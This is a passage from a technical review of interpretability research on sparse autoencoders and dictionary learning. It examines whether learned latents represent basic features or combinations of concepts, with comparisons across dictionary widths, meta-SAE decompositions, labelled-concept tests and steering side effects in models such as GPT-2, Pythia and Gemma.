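FISTA with the true dictionary, called the oracle, shows how much any method could recover. The paper gives two lower bounds for the oracle's MCC, 0.95 and 0.83, without explaining the difference. The 0.95 bound appears with results for combinations like those in training, across 50 to 10,000 concepts. The relevant bound for unseen pairs is 0.83, which the conclusion gives for held-out combinations. The two averages also cover different concepts, because nearly half of the concepts never occur in the held-out test, so their values are constant and no correlation can be computed.

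The oracle judged the strength of concept 1 with about 97% accuracy on held-out combinations, so these combinations still contain nearly all the information needed for the task, even with 10,000 concepts. However, an MCC of 0.83 is some way short of the "near-perfect" recovery that Barin Pacela and colleagues claim.

### Learned dictionaries and the amount of data

With up to 500 concepts, DL-FISTA learned a good dictionary and reached 92% accuracy on held-out combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the raw activations. (The paper's conclusion extends this advantage to 1,000 concepts.) With more concepts, it was less accurate than the probe, and its MCC dropped to about 0.3 at 10,000. Its scores on seen and unseen combinations stayed close, so the problem was a poor dictionary rather than the novelty of the combinations.

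SAEs had an MCC of 0.2 to 0.5 even on combinations like those in training. Giving them more activation dimensions helped up to a point, but their MCC stayed in this range even when the oracle was almost perfect. A probe on their latents was no more accurate on held-out combinations than a probe on the raw activations.

More data helped DL-FISTA but not the SAEs. With 100 concepts, DL-FISTA's MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 training inputs to about 0.98 with 1,000. With 1,000 or more inputs, its accuracy on held-out combinations was 88%, compared with 68% for the linear probe. ReLU and TopK SAEs leveled off at an MCC between 0.35 and 0.45, even with 100,000 inputs. The MCC of JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each latent, fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1 as the number of inputs grew.

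However, Barin Pacela and colleagues varied the amount of data only for 100 concepts. In the experiments with more concepts, they kept the training set at 5,000 inputs. Each input has ten active concepts, so each concept occurs about 500 times if there are 100 concepts, but only about five times if there are 10,000. With 100 concepts, DL-FISTA needed about 100 occurrences per concept to succeed and did poorly with ten. Its failure at 10,000 concepts may therefore be due to a shortage of data rather than a limit on how far dictionary learning can scale.

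### The encoder or the dictionary

To find out which part of an SAE fails, the researchers kept its decoder and replaced its encoder with FISTA. According to *Methods*, another page of the documentation, if FISTA also fails with this dictionary, the directions must be wrong.

Replacing the encoder with FISTA made little difference for most SAEs. The MCC stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4 with either method, while DL-FISTA reached 0.75 to 0.95 with its own dictionary at the sizes where it worked. Starting FISTA from the encoder's output didn't help either, because the problem has a single best solution for a fixed dictionary and FISTA reached it from any starting point. The decoder vectors had about the right lengths, so the error was in their directions.

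The penalty in FISTA was 1,000 times as strong as the one used to train the SAEs, so Barin Pacela and colleagues repeated the comparison with a range of penalties. At 5,000 concepts, the best penalty raised the MCC of some SAE dictionaries from about 0.25 to 0.4, compared with about 0.95 for the oracle.

TopK was an exception with 100 concepts. Its decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA reached an MCC of about 0.87 on held-out combinations with this dictionary. About half of the latents the TopK encoder activated were wrong, and its MCC was only about 0.4 even on ordinary test data, so the encoder apparently caused most of the error. A few rounds of DL-FISTA starting from the TopK dictionary raised the MCC to 0.94, while starting from a random dictionary took about 50 rounds to reach the same score.

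The main text reports that this advantage disappears with 5,000 concepts, where only about 3% of the latents that TopK activates are correct. A figure caption in the appendix instead reports a cosine above 0.9 for TopK at every size. The low share of correct latents doesn't show which is right, because a bad encoder could also cause it.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* draws opposite conclusions in the abstracts of its two versions. The March 2026 preprint names dictionary learning as the main obstacle and says that replacing the encoder doesn't close the gap. The published version, which appeared in conference proceedings in August 2026, identifies the amortization gap as the problem and reports that solving for each input helps substantially even with an SAE's dictionary. The preprint's results support each conclusion under different conditions. TopK with 100 concepts has a good dictionary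 but a poor encoder, while ReLU and JumpReLU have dictionaries so poor that no solver can make up for them.

### Probing two language models

Barin Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on activations from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They followed the sparse probing protocol of SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs. The protocol measures how well a classifier predicts labels from the learned activation values. For Pythia, they used dictionaries with 2,048 directions, trained them on 50,000 tokens and evaluated them on eight text-classification data sets. For Gemma, the dictionaries had 16,384 directions.

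The differences between the methods were small. They are also weak evidence about composition, because the protocol trains and tests each classifier on examples from the same data set and doesn't hold out any combination of concepts. A dictionary whose latents represent pairings of concepts could still do well if the classifier is allowed to add up several latents. The dictionaries were trained on only 50,000 tokens, so they may be far from what a full training run would produce.

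In synthetic experiments, the activation vector for a new pair of concepts is by construction the sum of the two concept directions. A real network may represent an unseen combination in some other way, in which case even a dictionary with the correct separate directions could fail a proper held-out test. *Beyond Decodability*, a study of vision models, found that models trained from scratch often allow a linear readout of each feature without representing the whole as a sum of its parts. A sum structure emerged only when the training data were very diverse.

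### Composition or another kind of error

The wrong directions in these experiments are weak evidence for composition because most of them are too far from the concepts. At 5,000 concepts, the SAEs' directions had cosines of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with their matched concepts, whereas a latent halfway between two perpendicular concepts would have a cosine of 0.71 with each. Random directions would score about 0.3, because among thousands of candidates some are similar by chance. This figure is this report's own estimate and assumes about 125 activation dimensions, based on the formula the researchers used to set them. The SAEs had therefore learned almost nothing about the individual concept directions.

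There is also little incentive to combine concepts in this data, because they rarely occur together. With 100 concepts and ten active at a time, two ordinary concepts occur together in about 5% of the inputs that contain either of them. With 10,000 concepts, the share is about 0.05%. An L1 penalty favors diagonal latents only when this share exceeds about 78%, according to the earlier calculation for strengths that vary uniformly.

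The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs were also under little pressure to be sparse. With 100 concepts, they activated about 90% of their latents on inputs that contained only ten concepts, so they had little to gain from replacing several active latents with one. *Sparse but Wrong* found that too high an L0 also produces mixed latents, and this is a more likely explanation for the results here. A stronger penalty might have given both designs better dictionaries.

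The three-concept example favors composition, but its result has another explanation. Barin Pacela and colleagues added a layer to the SAE's encoder, which made recovery of the training pairs almost perfect. On the held-out pair, the SAE still represented every input as one of the training pairs. Merged latents could cause this, but so could an encoder that has learned which latents occur together and never activates latents 1 and 3 together. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure in image generators, which received two coordinates as fully separate inputs but mixed them in later layers and failed on unseen combinations. Failure on a held-out pair therefore doesn't prove that the dictionary contains composed latents.

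The paper's measurements can't separate these explanations because they match each latent with a single concept. A better test would be to write each decoder direction as a sparse sum of the true concept directions, using FISTA with the true dictionary. A composed latent should have two or three large positive weights. To count as composed, a latent with two large weights would also have to stay inactive when only one of its concepts is present. A hedged latent should have one large weight and several small ones, and a poorly trained latent should have many weights with no clear pattern. Composed latents were visible in a plot of the plane in the two-by-two toy model of Anders, Neo and colleagues, but with hundreds of concepts, the sparse decomposition would have to replace the plot.

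The held-out design also provides a control, because concept 1 occurs in training with the first half of the concepts but never with the second. If co-occurrence causes the mixing, the latent that best matches concept 1 should contain more of the first half than of the second. Equal amounts of both would suggest that the SAE failed to learn the directions for some other reason.

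## Comparisons of language-model dictionaries of different sizes

The true features of a language model are unknown, but researchers can train dictionaries of several sizes on the same activations and compare them. If wide dictionaries learn more combinations of features, their latents should break down into the simpler latents of narrow ones. If they instead recover more of the network's own features, the latents of narrow dictionaries should reappear in wide ones.

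### A hundred latents for "the"

Bricken and colleagues came across the problem in 2023. Their wider dictionaries had a hundred or more latents for "the" in different kinds of text, and similar families for "a", "of" and punctuation marks. Narrow dictionaries tended to have latents for a word alone or a subject alone. As the dictionary grew, latents for a particular word in text on a particular subject replaced them.

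They had expected the network to represent "the" and physics separately, and they considered two explanations for what they found. The network may do this, but the L1 penalty pushes the SAE to learn features that combine the two, in which case a better training method would recover the separate features. Alternatively, the network may have its own feature for "the" in physics.

Bricken and colleagues believe that the network represents pairs, such as "the" in physics text, to some extent, because of how a one-layer model predicts the next word. Each feature raises or lowers the scores of possible next words. If "the" and physics have separate features, the scores are the sum of one list for words that follow "the" and another for words common in physics. That sum cannot favor a word that follows "the" unusually often in physics but not in other subjects, whereas a feature for the pair can.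 Some pairs clearly need their own feature. "Die" is an article in German and has to do with death or dice in English, so combining a single "die" feature with a language feature would be a clumsy way to predict the next word.

However, the argument also holds if the network keeps the separate features and adds a small correction for the pair, like the extra direction for blue squares discussed earlier. An L1-trained SAE would tend to merge both features and the correction into one latent.

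The families of latents can be used to measure the size of the correction. If the directions are plain sums, the difference between "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics should equal the same difference for "of". Any gap between the two differences is specific to particular pairs of token and subject. Bricken and colleagues did not report this test.

They did run a control for a different concern, that the latents might reflect only the statistics of text. They shuffled the language model's weights and trained an SAE on its activations. The SAE learned many latents for single words, but they could not make sense of most of the others. Training therefore gives the network structure that its input alone does not have. The control does not distinguish between the two explanations, though, because a trained network with separate features for words and subjects would also differ from a shuffled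 one.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries more systematically with a method they call SAE stitching. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and also used two published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. An SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its latents, so they could add a latent from one SAE to another and measure how the reconstruction error changed.

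Leask and colleagues call a latent from the larger SAE a novel latent if adding it to the smaller SAE lowers the reconstruction error, because it supplies information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the combined SAE is representing something twice. The added latent is then a reconstruction latent, and it has to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the larger dictionary's latents are sorted by their cosine similarity to those in the smaller one. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, a latent counts as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary is below 0.7, and as a reconstruction latent otherwise. For Gemma, a threshold of 0.4 better separated helpful additions from harmful ones. Each reconstruction latent is then linked to all the smaller dictionary's latents above the threshold, and whole linked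 groups are swapped at once.

The 1,536-latent dictionary, for example, has a latent for the phrase "make sure", while the closest latents in the 768-latent dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 2.70 when the "make sure" latent was inactive and 3.29 when it was active. The larger SAE's error rose by half as much. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%.

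Random variation in training cannot explain most of this, because when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart with similarity above 0.7. Narrow dictionaries evidently miss things that wider ones capture, as Peng and colleagues would also expect.

The evidence for composition comes from the reconstruction latents. Swapping them in almost always lowered L0, so the larger SAE represented similar information with fewer active latents. A composed latent should do this without improving the reconstruction, but the reported effect on the error is unclear. According to the main text, the swaps improved reconstruction on average, but according to an appendix caption, they generally increased the error. Both could be true if a few swaps brought large improvements. In that case, the latents added in those swaps would contain new information and would not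 be mere combinations.

Some reconstruction latents were similar to several latents in the smaller dictionary, which suggested to Leask and colleagues that the larger SAE had combined or interpolated between them. The 0.7 threshold makes this hard to interpret. A "blue square" latent halfway between perpendicular directions for "blue" and "square" has a similarity of 0.707 to each. If it tilts toward one by more than about half a degree, its similarity to the other falls below the threshold. An equal mixture of three perpendicular directions has a similarity of 0.58 to each, so it would count as novel. Most latents with two partners above 0.7 must therefore lie between partners that already resemble each other. (These figures follow from the geometry and do not appear in the paper.) Such a latent might represent something between two related concepts rather than a conjunction of unrelated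 ones.

### The parts of "Einstein"

To look for parts directly, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE. This meta-SAE resembles the sparse decomposition that would reveal composed latents in synthetic data, except that it has to learn the parts because the true features are unknown. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. Each direction is a training example, and the text that activates the latent plays no role at this stage.
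2. Train a BatchTopK SAE with 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, to rebuild each direction from about four of them on average.
3. Ask a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to describe each original latent from passages that activate it.
4. For each meta-latent, gather the original latents whose directions use it, and ask GPT-4o-mini what they have in common.

The best-known example is a latent for Albert Einstein, which breaks down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. A latent for rugby breaks down into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words that start with R. A latent for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

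The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions. To test whether the descriptions fit, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from a set that also included four random latents from the same SAE. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstruction got only slightly worse. They conclude that the latents of large dictionaries are often compositions of those in smaller ones.

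### Composed latents or related features

A direction can break down into parts even if the network represents the whole as one feature. Bricken and colleagues found that latents with similar meanings point in similar directions, and they attribute this mainly to features that have similar effects on the model's predictions. If a network has a separate feature for Einstein that lies near its features for scientists and for Germany, a meta-SAE will find the components they share. Similarly, few people would take the "king" and "queen" arithmetic in word embeddings to mean that the network has no representation of the word "queen".

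The variance the meta-SAE leaves unexplained is consistent with this alternative. If the average decoder direction is close to zero, explaining 55% of the variance corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.74 between a direction and its reconstruction, and the remainder is about two thirds as long as the direction. Some of the remainder may be noise or components excluded by the limit of four meta-latents, but some could be what distinguishes Einstein from Max Planck, who was also a famous German scientist.

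The Einstein example also differs from the blue square. Einstein was always a scientist, so a text about him may activate the network's features for scientists and Germans as well as a specific Einstein feature. If an SAE merges these features into one latent, that latent combines a component specific to Einstein with components from the more general features, as in feature absorption. Whether this counts as composition depends on whether anything specific to Einstein would remain after removing the general components.

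The similarity between meta-latents and the latents of a small SAE is ambiguous too. Suppose the network has a hundred distinct features for "the" that share a common component. A small SAE with room for only one of them would learn roughly their average, and so would a meta-SAE trained on the hundred directions. The two would match just as well as they would if "the" were a basic feature and the hundred latents were combinations.

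Leask and colleagues do not report two baselines that would help to interpret the 55%. The first is the equivalent figure for random directions. By a rough calculation, four directions chosen from 2,304 random ones would explain about 5% of a random direction in GPT-2's 768-dimensional space, and training the meta-SAE would probably not raise this above 15%. Since 55% is much higher, the decoder directions must have shared structure. But we would expect shared structure both if the latents are composed and if they represent related features, so this baseline cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

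A more informative baseline would use synthetic features that are basic by construction but have overlapping directions. For example, half of each direction's squared length could come from components shared with related features, and the other half from a component unique to that feature. A meta-SAE trained on these true directions could explain about half of their variance, even though none of the features is a combination of others. Researchers could then test whether the GPT-2 dictionary differs measurably from this case.

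The matching test also needs harder alternatives. When they are random, one correct topic is often enough to identify the latent, because a description that mentions science already separates Einstein from latents for commas or sports leagues. Some information also leaks, because GPT-4o-mini wrote each meta-latent's description from a group of latents that included the one it later had to identify. These groups contain about 85 latents on average, so one member usually has little influence on the description. A choice between Einstein and other physicists would show how much of the Einstein latent its meta-latents capture.

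Leask and colleagues state that latents often fail to be atomic "especially in larger SAEs", but they report a meta-SAE for only one dictionary. If width causes composition, equal-sized samples of directions from narrower dictionaries should be harder to break down. Researchers could also test whether the general parts are sufficient by replacing the Einstein direction with its reconstruction from meta-latents and checking whether GPT-2 still predicts words specific to Einstein.

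### Latents that persist in wider dictionaries

Peng and colleagues began with narrow dictionaries and looked for their latents in wider ones. They used two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, usually for search, while GPT-2 produces one vector per token. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million embedded questions and passages, at nine widths from 512 to 131,072. They set $k$, the number of active latents, to 32 in the four narrowest SAEs, 64 in the next three and 128 in the two widest.

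For each pair of dictionaries, an algorithm matched latents one to one, maximizing the number of matches with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two unrelated directions in a space of 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions would almost never be that similar by chance. A latent counts as persistent if it has a match in every wider dictionary. In the 4,096-wide dictionaries, 72.6% of latents were persistent for the Gemini model and 69.4% for Nemotron.

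Peng and colleagues also matched latents by how strongly their activations correlate across the training texts, again with a threshold of 0.7. This gave 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron. Common latents were more likely to persist than rare ones, as the group's recovery theorem predicts.

The headline persistence figure of about 70% comes from a favorable width. At a width of 512, persistence was 59% for Gemini and 51% for Nemotron. At 32,768, it was 49% and 39%, even though latents at that width had to match only two wider dictionaries instead of five.

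Some of this loss comes from randomness in training. When Peng and colleagues retrained the Gemini SAEs with a different random seed, 87% of latents had a match at a width of 4,096, but only 55% did at 32,768. Persistence across widths was 49% at 32,768, so widening the dictionary changed its latents only slightly more than retraining it did. A latent's failure to persist is therefore weak evidence that it has split or merged. The latent may represent one of many rare features, and each training run may learn a different selection of them.

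### Dictionaries trained on different texts

To test how much latents depend on the training data, Peng and colleagues trained 16,384-wide SAEs on five collections of text: the full mix, the Wikipedia-based data sets, the remaining data sets, and each half of a random split of the data sets. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in a dictionary trained on another collection. With principal component analysis (PCA), at most 15% of directions had a match, and the median was 1%.

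Eight of these ten pairs share training data, because the full mix contains the other four collections and each random half shares some data sets with both the Wikipedia-based and the non-Wikipedia collections. The range still shows considerable agreement, since even the lowest figure is above the PCA maximum.

PCA is an easy baseline to beat, however, because its directions have to be perpendicular and small changes in the data can rotate directions of similar variance into one another. K-means, which sorts texts into clusters around central points, would be a more informative baseline. Clusters about cooking or football might well appear in both collections, although a cluster center can combine many concepts. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs with k-means on how common their units are. Wider SAEs kept about as many common latents as narrow ones while adding rare ones, whereas k-means clusters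 became smaller. They did not test whether the cluster centers recur across data sets.

### General latents that disappear and return

Peng and colleagues then tested concepts that contain narrower ones, using three sets of labels: the first one or two letters of 200,000 English words, the country and continent of about 69,000 cities, and the biological classification of about 123,000 species. For each label, they chose the single latent and activation threshold that detected it best in part of the data and computed its F1 on the rest. Average F1 was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072 at every level of all three hierarchies.

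Some general latents worsened before they improved, most clearly the one for words that start with "a". The table shows how many words in four two-letter groups activated the "a" latent in each of three Gemini SAEs.

| Width | $k$ | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

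In the middle dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of the words that the "a" latent missed. Peng and colleagues wrote the directions of these latents as sums of directions from the widest dictionary. The "ab" latent was 0.85 times the widest dictionary's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction, so it contained a good part of the general feature. Each latent in the widest dictionary consisted of a single direction only because that dictionary supplied the parts. The calculation assumes that these latents are basic, so it cannot test whether they are.

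In the table, width and $k$ also changed together, so either could have caused the "a" latent to return. Peng and colleagues trained additional SAEs with $k = 128$ at widths of 512, 4,096 and 32,768, and the dip disappeared. They suggest that feature splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active latents, which agrees with the synthetic experiments in *Sparse but Wrong*. The control is incomplete because none of the additional SAEs has 2,048 latents, the width at which the table shows the problem.

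A higher $k$ did not improve every measure. When $k$ rose from 32 to 128, the share of persistent latents in the 4,096-wide dictionary fell from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron. Peng and colleagues take this as support for the usual practice of raising $k$ along with the width. *Sparse but Wrong* offers a possible reason, since its narrow dictionaries did best at a lower L0 than its wide ones. But the value of $k$ that made the general letter latents recoverable did not produce the most persistent dictionary, so it is hard to identify a single correct value from these tests.

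The widest Gemini dictionary also contains 114,762 pairs of latents, identified by Peng and colleagues, in which the broader latent is usually active when the narrower one is. Some of these pairs form chains, such as music to jazz to John Coltrane, or food to potatoes to hash browns. An SAE that always merged general features into specific ones could not produce such chains. However, the search allowed the broader latent to be inactive in up to about 30% of the cases where the narrower one is active, so partial absorption remains possible.

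These results all concern hierarchies. The recovery of "a" alongside "ab" shows that wide dictionaries can avoid absorption and splitting. This is only indirect evidence about combinations of independent concepts, for which Peng and colleagues report no comparable test.

Peng and colleagues extend their explanation to the largest published dictionaries. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and latents for other places in San Francisco had similar directions. Peng and colleagues attribute this similarity to a "San Francisco" feature that all these latents contain. They think the L1 penalty was too strong and that the shared feature would get its own latent if more latents were active.

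Templeton and colleagues report fewer than 300 active latents per token on average. Nobody knows whether that is too few. Peng and colleagues support their view with the two-letter prefixes, where the median similarity between the latents for different "a" prefixes was 0.144 in their 32,768-wide Gemini dictionary and 0.008 in the widest one. But $k$ was also twice as high there. Places in San Francisco may have similar directions in the network itself, in which case changing the SAE should not make them perpendicular.

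### Setting the two studies side by side

| | Leask and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B | Two embedding models |
| Unit of text for each vector | Token | Whole text |
| Widths | 768 to 98,304 (GPT-2), 16,384 and 32,768 (Gemma) | 512 to 131,072 |
| Active latents | 35 to 44 on average | 32 to 128, higher in wider SAEs |
| Question asked with the 0.7 threshold | Does a wide dictionary's latent resemble any latent in a narrower one? | Does a narrow dictionary's latent have a match in every wider one? |
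| Main result | Wide dictionaries add new latents and others that break down into parts | Many latents of narrow dictionaries remain in wider ones |

The two results are compatible because they describe different parts of a dictionary. Of the 4,096 latents in the narrower Gemini dictionary, 2,974 persist, but they match only about 2% of the 131,072 latents in the widest one. The persistent latents of the 32,768-wide dictionary match only 12%. Every persistent latent could therefore be a basic feature while most of the remaining latents are combinations. Many latents in GPT-2's 49,152-wide dictionary could also be combinations, even if it had kept every latent of the narrower ones.

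The main disagreement is about what causes composition. Leask and colleagues attribute it to the sparsity penalty and doubt that any width yields a complete set of basic features. Their GPT-2 dictionaries had between 42 and 44 active latents per token at every width from 3,072 up, so that number hardly changed while the dictionary grew 32-fold. If Peng and colleagues are right, combined directions should appear in this setting. The GPT-2 experiments therefore don't show that widening a dictionary leads to composition when the number of active latents also increases.

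The embedding experiments can't settle the question for GPT-2 either. A whole passage may involve more concepts than a single token, so a $k$ that suits passages may not suit tokens. Embedding models also aim to place similar texts close together, whereas a language model's features have to support predictions of the next word, which makes it useful to represent pairs such as "the" in physics. Peng and colleagues name the internal activations of language models as a natural next test.

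Researchers could test the two explanations by training several 49,152-wide SAEs on GPT-2 with different numbers of active latents, for example 40, 100 and 200, and fitting the same kind of meta-SAE to each. If a shortage of active latents causes the combinations, the meta-SAE should explain less of the variance as the number of active latents rises. If related features share directions in the network, it should explain about the same amount each time. Poorly trained latents could also cause a drop, because noisy directions are hard to decompose, so researchers would need to rule them out.

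### Whether a composed latent can persist

Peng and colleagues treat persistence across dictionary sizes as a sign of basic features, but a composed latent can persist too. A combination common enough to have its own latent in a narrow dictionary may well have one in a wider dictionary. Under an L1 penalty, as the earlier calculations showed, a pair latent remains useful even after "the" and "mathematics" have latents of their own. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose could therefore appear at every width. With TopK it might disappear, but only if $k$ is high enough for nearly all the texts that contain the pair.

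Their own example shows that a mixed direction can pass the 0.7 similarity threshold. The 2,048-wide dictionary's "ab" latent has a weight of 0.85 on the widest dictionary's "ab" direction. The widest dictionary's two-letter directions are nearly perpendicular to each other, and if its "a" direction is also nearly perpendicular to them, the cosine similarity between the two "ab" latents is about 0.85. The two latents therefore count as a match, although in Peng and colleagues' terms the narrower dictionary's latent is a molecule and the wider dictionary's is an atom.

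The threshold is also just low enough for an equal mixture of two features to match either one. If a narrow dictionary has a "blue square" latent and a wider one has separate latents for "blue" and "square", "blue square" has a similarity of 0.707 with each. It would therefore count as persistent even though the wider dictionary had split it. Peng and colleagues repeat their count at thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8, and 0.8 rules out this match, though not the "ab" latent. Matching by activation also rules out the "blue square" match, because the correlation between "blue square" and "blue" is only 0.5. But a pair latent that stays the same at every width would still pass the activation test.

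Agreement between data sets has a similar weakness. Two random halves of a collection of data sets probably contain many of the same common combinations of concepts, and so do Wikipedia and other English text. A more demanding experiment would train one SAE on texts in which a subject usually appears in questions and another on texts in which it usually appears in statements, keeping the subject and questions each equally common in both sets of texts. Latents for the subject and for questions should then match across the two dictionaries, while latents that merge them should appear mainly in the dictionary trained on texts that often combine them.

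## Tests against labelled concepts in text

A latent that appears at every dictionary width may still represent a common combination of concepts. Researchers can check this more directly using text with known attributes. If they know the tense and topic of every sentence, they can look for a separate latent for each attribute and see whether any latent tracks both. They can also change a latent's activation and measure which attributes change later in the model.

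### Four concepts with adjustable correlation

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) built such a test with a grammar that generates English sentences at random. Every sentence is labelled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). There are 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences.

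The researchers correlate positive sentiment with the science domain by repeating training sentences that combine the two. They can set the correlation anywhere from 0 to 1, but the concepts remain uncorrelated in the test sentences, so a latent that merges them would make mistakes on test sentences that have only one. A second series of experiments correlates the past tense with the passive voice.

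The strongest correlations should favor composed latents. Suppose positive sentiment and science occur equally often, each in 25% to 50% of sentences. At a correlation of 0.9, between 86% and 90% of the sentences with at least one of them have both (an original calculation). This is above the 78% threshold given earlier for features of varying strength under an L1 penalty. At a correlation of 0.5, the share is 45% to 60%, which is below the threshold.

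The researchers trained four kinds of SAE on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Two were the usual ReLU and TopK designs. The third, SpADE, makes weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged in activation space. The fourth, the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), learns from the difference between two sentences' activation vectors and can, in theory, identify concepts that ordinary SAEs can't. The comparison also included linear probes trained on the labels, the models' own neurons, an untrained SAE and public SAEs trained on ordinary text.

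For each concept value, such as "past" or "science", Mueller and colleagues chose the latent that correlated best with it in training and measured that correlation on the test sentences. Probes did much better than SAEs until the correlation between the concepts reached 0.9. The average scores of probes and SpADE held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then fell, while those of SSAEs held steady up to 1. However, this average covers all 11 concept values, and the researchers correlated only two of them, so it isn't very sensitive to merging.

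A second set of scores comes closer to the question of composition. The researchers trained classifiers to predict the concepts from all the latents and recorded how much each latent contributed. If $P_{ij}$ is the share of latent $i$'s importance that belongs to concept $j$, and there are $K$ concepts, the latent's disentanglement is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j} P_{ij} \log_K P_{ij}.$$

A latent's disentanglement is 1 if the latent matters for only one concept and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. In the colored-shapes example, with color and shape as the two concepts, the six separate latents would each have a disentanglement of 1 and the nine pair latents would each have 0. A related score, completeness, is 1 if a concept depends on a single latent and falls toward 0 as more latents share the concept.

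All the SAE designs had high disentanglement and low completeness across the range of correlations, meaning that most latents responded to at most one labelled concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. This is the pattern of feature splitting, unlike "blue square", where one latent responds to two concepts. Classifiers could recover the concepts almost perfectly from all the latents, but they generally needed about ten latents per concept to come close to their best performance. With ReLU SAEs, performance was still improving at 50 latents per concept.

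A perfect disentanglement score doesn't rule out composition with unlabelled concepts. A dictionary could split the past tense into separate latents for "walked", "measured" and so on, each combining the tense with one verb. These latents would still score perfectly because each matters for only one of the four labelled concepts. Since the sentences come from a grammar, researchers could label the verbs too and check whether the score drops.

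The SAEs were also only weakly constrained to be sparse. The ReLU SAEs activated between 41% and 50% of their latents, and the TopK SAEs activated 128. *Sparse but Wrong* and Peng and colleagues suggest that composed latents result from allowing too few active latents. If so, these settings were unlikely to produce many composed latents.

### Side effects of steering

Mueller and colleagues then tested whether changing a latent affects only its own concept. They took the latent that correlated most strongly with a concept value and set its activation to five times its highest value in training. To isolate the effect, they added back the SAE's reconstruction error. Probes on the model's final layer measured how the log-odds of every concept value shifted.

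The researchers define a latent's selectivity as its effect on the intended value divided by the sum of its effects on the values of all other concepts. A selectivity of 1 means the side effects add up to as much as the intended effect. The table shows the average selectivity at two levels of correlation between positive sentiment and science.

| SAE | Pythia, correlation 0.1 | Pythia, correlation 0.9 | Gemma, correlation 0.1 | Gemma, correlation 0.9 |
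|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Steering usually moved the intended concept in the right direction, but the side effects were large. The selectivity scale somewhat exaggerates them, because its sum covers seven to nine concept values and counts a shift from present to past twice. A selectivity of 0.3 corresponds to an average side effect of roughly 40% of the intended effect, and 0.84 to about 15%. Some latents did much better than average, and the best had a selectivity of 1.29.

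If merged concepts caused most of these side effects, selectivity should fall as the correlation rises. It fell clearly only for the TopK SAE on Pythia, and the overall pattern of side effects stayed similar, so most of them must have another cause, such as overlapping directions in the model or an activation far outside its normal range. Averages could still hide a change in the latents for science and positive sentiment. In one example, the researchers steered Gemma toward science after the words "Once upon a time". With an SAE trained without the correlation, Gemma wrote about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. With a correlation of 1, the girl had a heart condition and was also "brave", a word that a merged latent might add, although this is only one continuation.

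The researchers also steered two latents at once. Each latent affected several concepts, but the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects ($R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00). This result is nearly guaranteed for SSAEs, because the researchers edit and measure the same final layer and a linear probe's output is additive. It is more informative for the other designs, where the edit passes through half of the model's layers before the probe measures its effect.

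Side effects are thus weak evidence of composition. Mueller and colleagues also cite a finding that the latents that detect a concept in the input mostly differ from those that control it in the output, so a latent can detect a concept cleanly and still be a poor choice for steering.

### Supervised dictionaries for indirect objects

The four concepts in that study are categories the researchers chose. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, instead used a task for which earlier work had traced the information that the network uses. GPT-2 small has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with the name that occurs only once. Three attributes describe each prompt:

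- **IO**, the indirect object, which is the correct answer (Mary).
- **S**, the subject, which is the repeated name (John).
- **Pos**, which records whether the indirect object or the subject comes first.

The researchers compute a vector for every value of each attribute. The vector for Mary as the indirect object is the mean activation over prompts with this value, minus the mean over all prompts:

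$$u_{\text{IO=Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{IO} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a].$$

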